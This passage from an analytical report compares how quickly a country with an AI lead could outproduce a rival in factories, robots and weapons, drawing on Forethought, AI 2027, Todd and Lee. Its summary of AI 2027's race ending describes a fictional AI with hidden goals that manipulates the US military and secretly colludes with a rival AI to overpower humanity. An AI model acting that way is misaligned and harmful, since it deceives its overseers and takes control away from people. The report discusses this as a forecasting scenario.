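If the rival starts out making three times as much as the leader and doubles its output every three years, while the leader doubles its output every year, the leader catches up after about 2.4 years. The answer depends heavily on what *R* measures. The table uses the same doubling times with the ratios between China and the United States.

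| What *R* measures | *R* | Years until yearly outputs match |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing value added | 1.65 | 1.1 |
| Invented example | 3 | 2.4 |
| Robots installed in 2025 | 9.2 | 4.8 |

Matching the rival's stock of weapons takes longer than matching its yearly output. In the invented example, the leader's total production since the start takes 3.7 years to catch up with the rival's, because the rival made more in each of the early years.

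Better weapons let the leader match its rival sooner. Under the square law, making each aircraft four times as deadly has the same effect as doubling the number of aircraft, so the leader needs only half the rival's output. In the same example, it would reach that output after about 11 months.

If the leader starts expanding late, the time it needs to match the rival grows by more than the delay. If the leader spends a year on permits and construction without growing, while the rival keeps doubling every three years, the leader catches up after 3.9 years instead of 2.4. Each year of waiting adds *T*₂/(*T*₂ − *T*₁) years to the catch-up time, which is 1.5 here.

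The rival may also automate before the leader has caught up. Suppose the rival starts with three times the leader's output and doubles it every three years, while the leader doubles its own every year. Once the rival copies the leader's methods and also doubles every year, the ratio between their outputs stays the same.

| When the rival starts doubling every year | Rival's output compared with the leader's from then on |
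|---|---|
| After 6 months | 2.4 times |
| After 1 year | 1.9 times |
| After 2 years | 1.2 times |
| After 3 years | 0.75 times |

All these figures are optimistic for the leader because they assume its output doubles every year from the first day. If its output instead followed the path Binder expects for electricity generation, it would double in about four years and again in another two. Even if the rival never automated and grew by only 5% a year, the leader would then need about four years to catch up if the rival started with 1.65 times its output, or about six years if the rival started with three times its output.

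### The case for the leader

Binder writes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. This is correct if both countries start at the same size and the one behind does not grow during those two years. If the rival starts three times as large and also does not grow, the leader would end up with only a third more production.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) makes a more ambitious argument, which its author, Tom Davidson, calls speculative. When all economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. But if machines can build more machines and also improve them, an economy may grow faster as it gets larger, so the largest economy's share of world output would keep rising. That share might eventually exceed 99% without the country attacking anyone.

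In Forethought's simplified model, output follows *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is the starting output and *k* is the same for every country. If one economy starts 1.5 times as large as another and would, on paper, reach infinite output in ten years, it would be twice as large as the other after five years and six times as large after nine.

The United States has about 25% of world output, so the other countries could form a trading bloc with 75% and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest combined. Forethought thinks AI could lift the American share to about 70%, because Britain's share rose eightfold in the industrial revolution. A 25% share can't rise eightfold, but an eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's would bring the share to 73%. One historical case is weak evidence for that figure, and Britain's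 rise took generations.

The United States and its allies already have more than half of world output, so they could form the winning bloc themselves. Cutting off trade would hurt their economies at first, partly because no country can make advanced chips alone. Forethought argues that a leader might accept even a temporary fall in output of two-thirds if its economy would soon be doubling every year or faster.

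The most serious objection is that countries behind the leader can copy its technology instead of inventing their own. They can take apart its robots, train their models on its models' answers, and hire its experts or hack their computers. Forethought concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop such copying.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks secrets would be easier to keep once AI systems did all the research, because no human employees would know enough to leak them. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow the world if it was years ahead, or perhaps only months, and nobody attacked or embargoed it. Avoiding both would be hard, since other governments would have strong reasons to attack or impose an embargo.

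In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether a country whose economy is twice as large as its rival's could be 30 years ahead in technology. Past economies took about 30 years to double, which is probably where the figure comes from. But a country can also double its output by building more of the same factories, which would give it more weapons without making them better.

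### The case for the rival

China may match American AI within months and then apply it to a larger industrial base. That larger base can outweigh the AI lead. If industrial output takes four years to double for the first time, a country that produces 1.65 times as much as another is almost three years of growth ahead. A six-month head start at that pace would raise the AI leader's output by only about 9%.

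Chinese companies also tend to build large plants in about half the time Western companies take. Under the growth equation from the previous section, an economy that could otherwise double every 12 months would take about 16 months to double with Chinese building times and 19 with Western ones. If both countries had the same AI, China's advantage in output would grow by roughly half over five years. Joerg Gnamm of the consultancy Bain similarly says that China increasingly sets the standard for industrial speed (Zhang 2026, *China's manufacturing increasingly defining the global benchmark*, in the state-owned China Daily).

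China is also strong in the goods that an industrial explosion needs first. Lyu and Chen cite the Wall Street Journal, which called the country "a factory for factories" because it exports more and more of the machinery and parts that other manufacturers use. The first doubling is so slow because such machinery is in short supply.

An AI lead could move production away from the leader even if the lead lasted. Forethought expects most manufacturing to take place outside the United States after human-level AI arrives, because most of the world's factories and workers are already abroad. For instance, American AI might direct workers in German factories to build robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. If Washington banned American companies from selling AI to foreign factories, those companies would lose revenue and perhaps lose customers to Chinese AI companies.

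Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether authoritarian states could achieve industrial dominance even if they don't reach human-level AI first. A government that can override local objections may build faster. Binder warns that China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base if it automated and the United States refused to.

### What would decide the outcome

The leader's best hope is for its industrial output to grow extremely fast while its AI lead lasts. Output that doubles every year grows by a factor of 1.4 in six months, which is less than China's present advantage in manufacturing. With monthly doubling, the factor is 64. Forethought considers doubling times of weeks plausible in the long run, but neither country could start at that pace, and the slow early years give the rival time to obtain similar AI.

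A rival also needs enough computer chips to run its AI across thousands of factories. If American export controls kept China short of chips, China could have a model as good as America's and still automate more slowly. Chinese limits on magnet and battery exports could slow American robot makers as they tried to expand.

Allies could change the starting point more than either country's AI could. The United States, the eurozone and Japan together have about 37% of world manufacturing, compared with China's 28%. If they pooled their production, *R* would fall from 1.65 to about 0.76, and they would have no overall gap to close. They would still be far behind in some industries, such as shipbuilding, where South Korean and Japanese yards together hold only 25% of the world's orders.

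How much extra factories help also depends on the type of weapon. They help most with drones and decoys, which both sides expect to lose in large numbers. They would do less to offset a sensor that could find every submarine, because it could find any additional submarines too.

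## What timelines do AI scenarios give for robots and weapons?

Forecasts of how soon superhuman AI would lead to mass production of robots range from a few months to more than a decade. In the fastest scenario that relies on factories, robot output is on track to reach a million a month within five months. In the slowest forecast, going from a good prototype to 100 million or more robots takes 10 to 20 years. Hardly any of the forecasters estimate how long it would take to build a decisive military force.

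### The buildup in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. AI takes over most AI research during 2027, and the story then has two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues with AI that secretly has its own goals. In the "slowdown" ending, it goes back and builds safer models.

By mid-2028 in the race ending, OpenBrain's Agent-5 is far more capable than the best people in every field. It persuades the US military that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, and it promises weapons to counter them. Both countries then create special economic zones, where governments waive red tape and AI plans production. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs take jobs there for the high pay. Agent-5 uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct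 them in every detail of building the factories.

The zones make a million new robots a month by the end of 2028. Some of the new capacity goes to weapons, but most goes to building more factories. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that such a robot economy would double in about a year on its own, and faster while it can buy from the human economy. In Binder's model, the whole economy takes four or five years to double for the first time. The zones can grow faster because they start small and can draw on machines and materials from everyone else.

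The suggested weapons include a few thousand undersea drones to find and follow enemy nuclear submarines. Spies could also smuggle in small attack drones and launch them at data centres and military bases from a few kilometres away. By 2029 both countries have new nuclear missiles, new interceptors and insect-sized drones that poison soldiers.

In this ending, the American and Chinese AIs secretly agree to share power, and by late 2029 they could overpower humanity. A decisive force therefore appears about two years after Agent-5, but the AIs control it, so even the country that had the AI lead doesn't win the arms race.

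The factories come sooner in the slowdown ending. In February 2028, OpenBrain's AI is better than top experts at nearly every mental task, and both countries announce special economic zones. The United States builds about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain starts converting factories, and output is projected to reach a million robots a month by the middle of the year, counting vehicles and factory equipment as well as humanoids.

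By May the zones are running and the Pentagon has first claim on the robots. The robot army is more advanced than human armies but much smaller. The two countries agree to a treaty in July, before either has a decisive force.

### Reasons for the speed

Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) could convert factories about five times as fast as governments did in the Second World War. The AI would tell each worker which part to install while phoning every supplier and tracking every delivery. Their main recent example is a huge data centre that, according to the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk built in about a tenth of the usual time. They take this claim "with a massive grain of salt".

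They also calculate that a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. This is weak evidence that a factory could reproduce itself that quickly. A car plant buys most of its parts, so much of that weight comes from other factories, and cars are easier to make than the machine tools a new plant needs.

Scott Alexander, one of AI 2027's five authors, is "skeptical" of this pace, though he has only rough intuitions to set against his co-authors' research. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he compares the conversion to Willow Run, Ford's wartime bomber plant. The scenario's reasoning is that superintelligent AI could do in one year what 1940s bureaucrats did in three. Alexander does expect AI to get the money, political support and factories it needs, partly because a government that delayed for more than a year would fall far behind its rival.

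Cutting three years to one is a threefold speed-up. A fivefold speed-up would cut them to about seven months, which is still longer than the present AI lead. In an online discussion, another co-author called the scenario's account of industrial growth an "extremely unconfident best guess".

### What the authors have revised

The team has changed its forecasts several times, mostly about when the crucial AI will arrive. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues said that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI when they published, but their median estimates were later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July.

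The forecasts then moved earlier. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The team's dates shifted only slightly in August (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

The forecasts changed much more in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that AI better than the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, which measures AI abilities, that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold acceleration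 to AI itself, which would put actual progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of this by November.

An earlier start would bring the first robot factories forward, but it wouldn't make them any quicker to build.

The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, this slowdown still has "economic growth roughly doubling every year". If that means output doubles every year, the team thinks AI short of superintelligence would be enough for very fast industrial growth.

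### Converting the world's car factories

Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimates how many robots the world could make if AI could control them well enough to do many physical jobs. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms in all. If the same factories made 80-kilogram humanoids instead, and produced half as much by weight, they could make about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds to a billion. He thinks reaching that rate might take less than five years.

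Todd's method also shows how robot production in *AI 2027* could rise from 100,000 a month to a million. A tenth of American car factories make 100,000 cars a month. At the same 50% efficiency, that capacity is equivalent by weight to about 940,000 humanoids a month.

But weight is a poor measure of how hard something is to make. A humanoid has many more motors and joints than its weight suggests, and Todd accepted a reader's point that he should have allowed another factor of two for this. Converting car plants also wouldn't solve the shortage of precision gears. Another reader told Todd that the assembly plant very rarely limits production, because several layers of suppliers have to deliver first. That reader expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years.

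Todd expects the expansion to take much longer if nobody converts the car factories. If production doubled every year, it would take 17 years to grow from 10,000 robots a year to a billion. He guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion two to ten times as fast as past ones.

On LessWrong, a commenter on *How quickly could robots scale up* suggested that even without superintelligence, robot output could grow tenfold a year, as American combat aircraft production nearly did early in the Second World War. At that rate, output would rise from 10,000 robots to a billion in five years. Todd replied that wartime industry had never sustained such growth for five years.

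The table starts from the 50,000 humanoids that Counterpoint Research expects for 2026 and shows how much the growth rate matters. The wartime rates come from Denain and Rivière's figures.

| Yearly growth | Basis | Years to a million a year | Years to a billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | The commenter's suggestion | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| 4.65-fold | Synthetic rubber in the Second World War | 1.9 | 6.4 |
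| 3.1-fold | Humanoids from 2025 to 2026 | 2.6 | 8.8 |
| 2.8-fold | US fighters in the Second World War | 2.9 | 9.6 |
| 2-fold | Todd's slow case | 4.3 | 14.3 |

The same commenter guessed that with superintelligent AI in charge and governments waiving red tape, the world could be making a billion humanoid robots a year within about a year. Todd agreed that another fivefold speed-up sounded plausible. However, to reach that rate in a year from 50,000 a year, output would have to double about every 25 days. Batteries also came up in the discussion as a problem, since a billion robots a year might need ten times the world's present lithium production.

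### Two slower forecasts

The forum post *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* describes a scenario in which AI improves itself long before it transforms industry. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, and "takeoff" here means a rapid leap to superintelligence.

In this scenario, AI learns to train its own successors between 2028 and 2032. Robots become useful for most work two or three years later. Manufacturers then spend three to five years converting existing industry, until the robot industry is about as large as today's car industry. If it then doubles every year, it grows a thousandfold in ten years, by 2044–2050.

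The delay arises because today's models pick up deep new skills when a developer trains the next version, which takes weeks or months and many chips. Even if AI ran the training, it would still have to wait for the chips. The post predicts that growth in computing power will slow sharply from about 2032, because the machines that print advanced chips and the workers who make them are scarce. A thousand times as many chips would shorten the wait, but only robot-run industry could supply that many.

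The author means the twenty years as an upper limit. The author gives a 50% chance of takeoff by 2032 and thinks someone could at any time invent a faster way for AI to learn. One reader thought robot production would also start sooner than the post suggests, because investors and governments will fund an industry before it is profitable if they consider it strategically important, as they did with data centres.

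The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects slow progress because robots are physically hard to make and maintain. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, an exchange in the magazine Asterisk, he estimates that once a robot has all the abilities of a person, it would take another 10 to 20 years to have 100 million or a billion robots like it that are cheap and easy to repair. He thinks today's humanoid robots are far from having those abilities, because their hands are crude and the robots wear out quickly.

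Lee's main example is Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches. When he wrote about the robots six years earlier, they already worked well and he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a great deal since then, but that hasn't happened. Lee suspects that repairs, human labour and thin profits slowed their spread. An army would pay for useful robots even if they made no profit, but it would still have to repair them.

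His estimate is less pessimistic than it sounds, because going from one prototype to 100 million robots in 10 to 20 years would require the number to double every 4.5 to 9 months, about as fast as humanoid output is growing now. At that steady pace, the number of robots would pass a million after 7.5 to 15 years. A maker that could build the new model on existing production lines would start well ahead of that schedule.

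Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks robots are limited mainly by their AI, and less by their bodies. In a debate with Lee about when AI could survive and grow without any people, Cotra said this was more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty. Surviving without people is much harder than building a strong army, which can rely on human miners, mechanics and chipmakers. Even Lee thinks AI could run a society of human workers wearing cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them.

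### Could AI skip the factories?

The fastest forecast replaces ordinary factories with nanotechnology, here meaning molecule-sized machines that can build things and copy themselves. The *AI 2027* author who was very unsure about the industrial forecast puts the probability that superintelligent AI would design and build such machines in under three months between 5% and 50%. The person he was debating agreed that it was above 5%.

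In his account, AI first makes itself vastly better than human scientists and works out most of the theory. It then pays perhaps thousands of biology and physics laboratories around the world to run only the experiments needed to choose between the best designs. Cotra describes a similar route, in which AI directs people and robots in laboratories to make tiny, partly biological machines.

Bacteria already copy themselves within hours, so self-copying machines of this size are physically possible. The assumption that theory could replace nearly all trial and error is harder to defend. If each experiment took a week, three months would allow only about 13 rounds of experiments. More laboratories would make each round more informative but could not add rounds. The machines would also have to work outside the laboratory, find enough energy and raw materials, and do something useful in a war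 without harming the side that released them.

Lee thinks such technology might take decades to develop, even with very capable AI. Nobody has built anything close to it, so past industrial growth is a poor guide to how long it would take. Still, it is one of the few ways a six-month lead could matter more than a rival's factories.

### Why the forecasts differ

The table compares the forecasts on the same measures where possible. Denain and Rivière fall in the middle. They expect 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year to be achievable by the end of 2030.

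| Forecast | What starts the clock | Time to a million robots a year | Time to a decisive force | Legal and political help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, slowdown ending | AI better than top experts, February 2028 | Under 5 months | None before the treaty | Special zones and government backing |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, race ending | Agent-5, about the end of 2027 | Under 1 year | About 2 years, for the AIs | Special zones |
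| Denain and Rivière | Robots that can do most manual work, end of 2027 | Under 3 years | No estimate | No special powers |
| Todd, with car factories | Robots that can do many physical jobs | Under 5 years | No estimate | No ban on robots |
| *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* | AI that trains its successors, 2028–2032 | Under 8 years | No estimate | No ban or pause |
| Lee | A robot with a person's abilities | 7.5–15 years at a steady pace | No estimate | Normal regulation |
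| Nanotechnology | AI vastly better than human scientists | Not needed | No estimate, but first machines in under 3 months | Access to many laboratories |

Much of the disagreement is about whether better AI would quickly produce a good robot. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume it would, because AI could use realistic simulations and data from robots already in service, and would therefore need far fewer physical trials. Lee's timeline starts only once such a robot exists.

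The scenarios also differ widely in how much AI could speed up factory construction. If converting a factory takes three years with human managers, a fivefold speed-up cuts that to about seven months, while a 20% speed-up cuts it only to two and a half years. No experiment has tested a fivefold speed-up in a factory. The fastest factory forecasts also assume legal help to avoid permit delays.

Robot production figures also depend heavily on what counts as a robot. The world already makes more than a million robot vacuum cleaners a month. *AI 2027* includes machine tools that are fixed in place on the factory floor. A million of those would do far more for industry than a million vacuum cleaners, but neither count measures how many robots could fight.

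The military dates are the weakest part of these forecasts. *AI 2027*'s account of 2028 includes no time for testing weapons, making explosives or training units, although these have delayed real programmes by years. Small drones might avoid much of that delay, but new nuclear missiles and interceptors built to hit them would not.

### What had happened by late 2026

Most forecasters underestimated progress in AI itself. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in October, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated it most.

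| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

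Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. They most underestimated the speed of progress on work that AI can do on a computer, where developers can copy an improvement immediately.

This is weak evidence that AI will also build factories faster than people expect. Better AI would make robots useful sooner, and it might speed up factory design. But the scored forecasts didn't cover how quickly anyone could obtain machine tools, precision gears or explosives. AI also can't yet do most manual work, so its small effect on the economy so far doesn't show how fast output would grow once it can.

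Production of humanoid robots is on course to grow 3.1-fold in 2026, faster than the yearly doubling in Todd's slow case, though few of these robots work in industry yet. If production kept growing at that rate, it would pass a million robots a year in 2029 without help from superintelligent AI.

Making a million humanoids a month by mid-2028 would be much harder. Output in 2026 averages a little over 4,000 a month, so it would have to double every three months, about twice as fast as it does now. *AI 2027* also counts other machines toward its target, which makes the target easier to reach, but installations of industrial robots are growing much more slowly than humanoid output.

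The last stage of Ford's Louisville conversion alone will take at least ten months. In the slowdown ending, factories start converting and approach a million robots a month in less than five months. Ford has no superintelligent AI to help it, so the comparison doesn't refute the scenario, but it shows how much time such an AI would have to save.

Weapons production has mostly lagged behind official plans, whereas AI progress has beaten forecasts. The US Army's shell plan and the Replicator drone programme both fell far short of their targets. Officials have reasons to announce ambitious targets, so these misses may exaggerate the problem. Even so, recent weapons production doesn't support expecting factories to beat their schedules because AI beat its forecasts.
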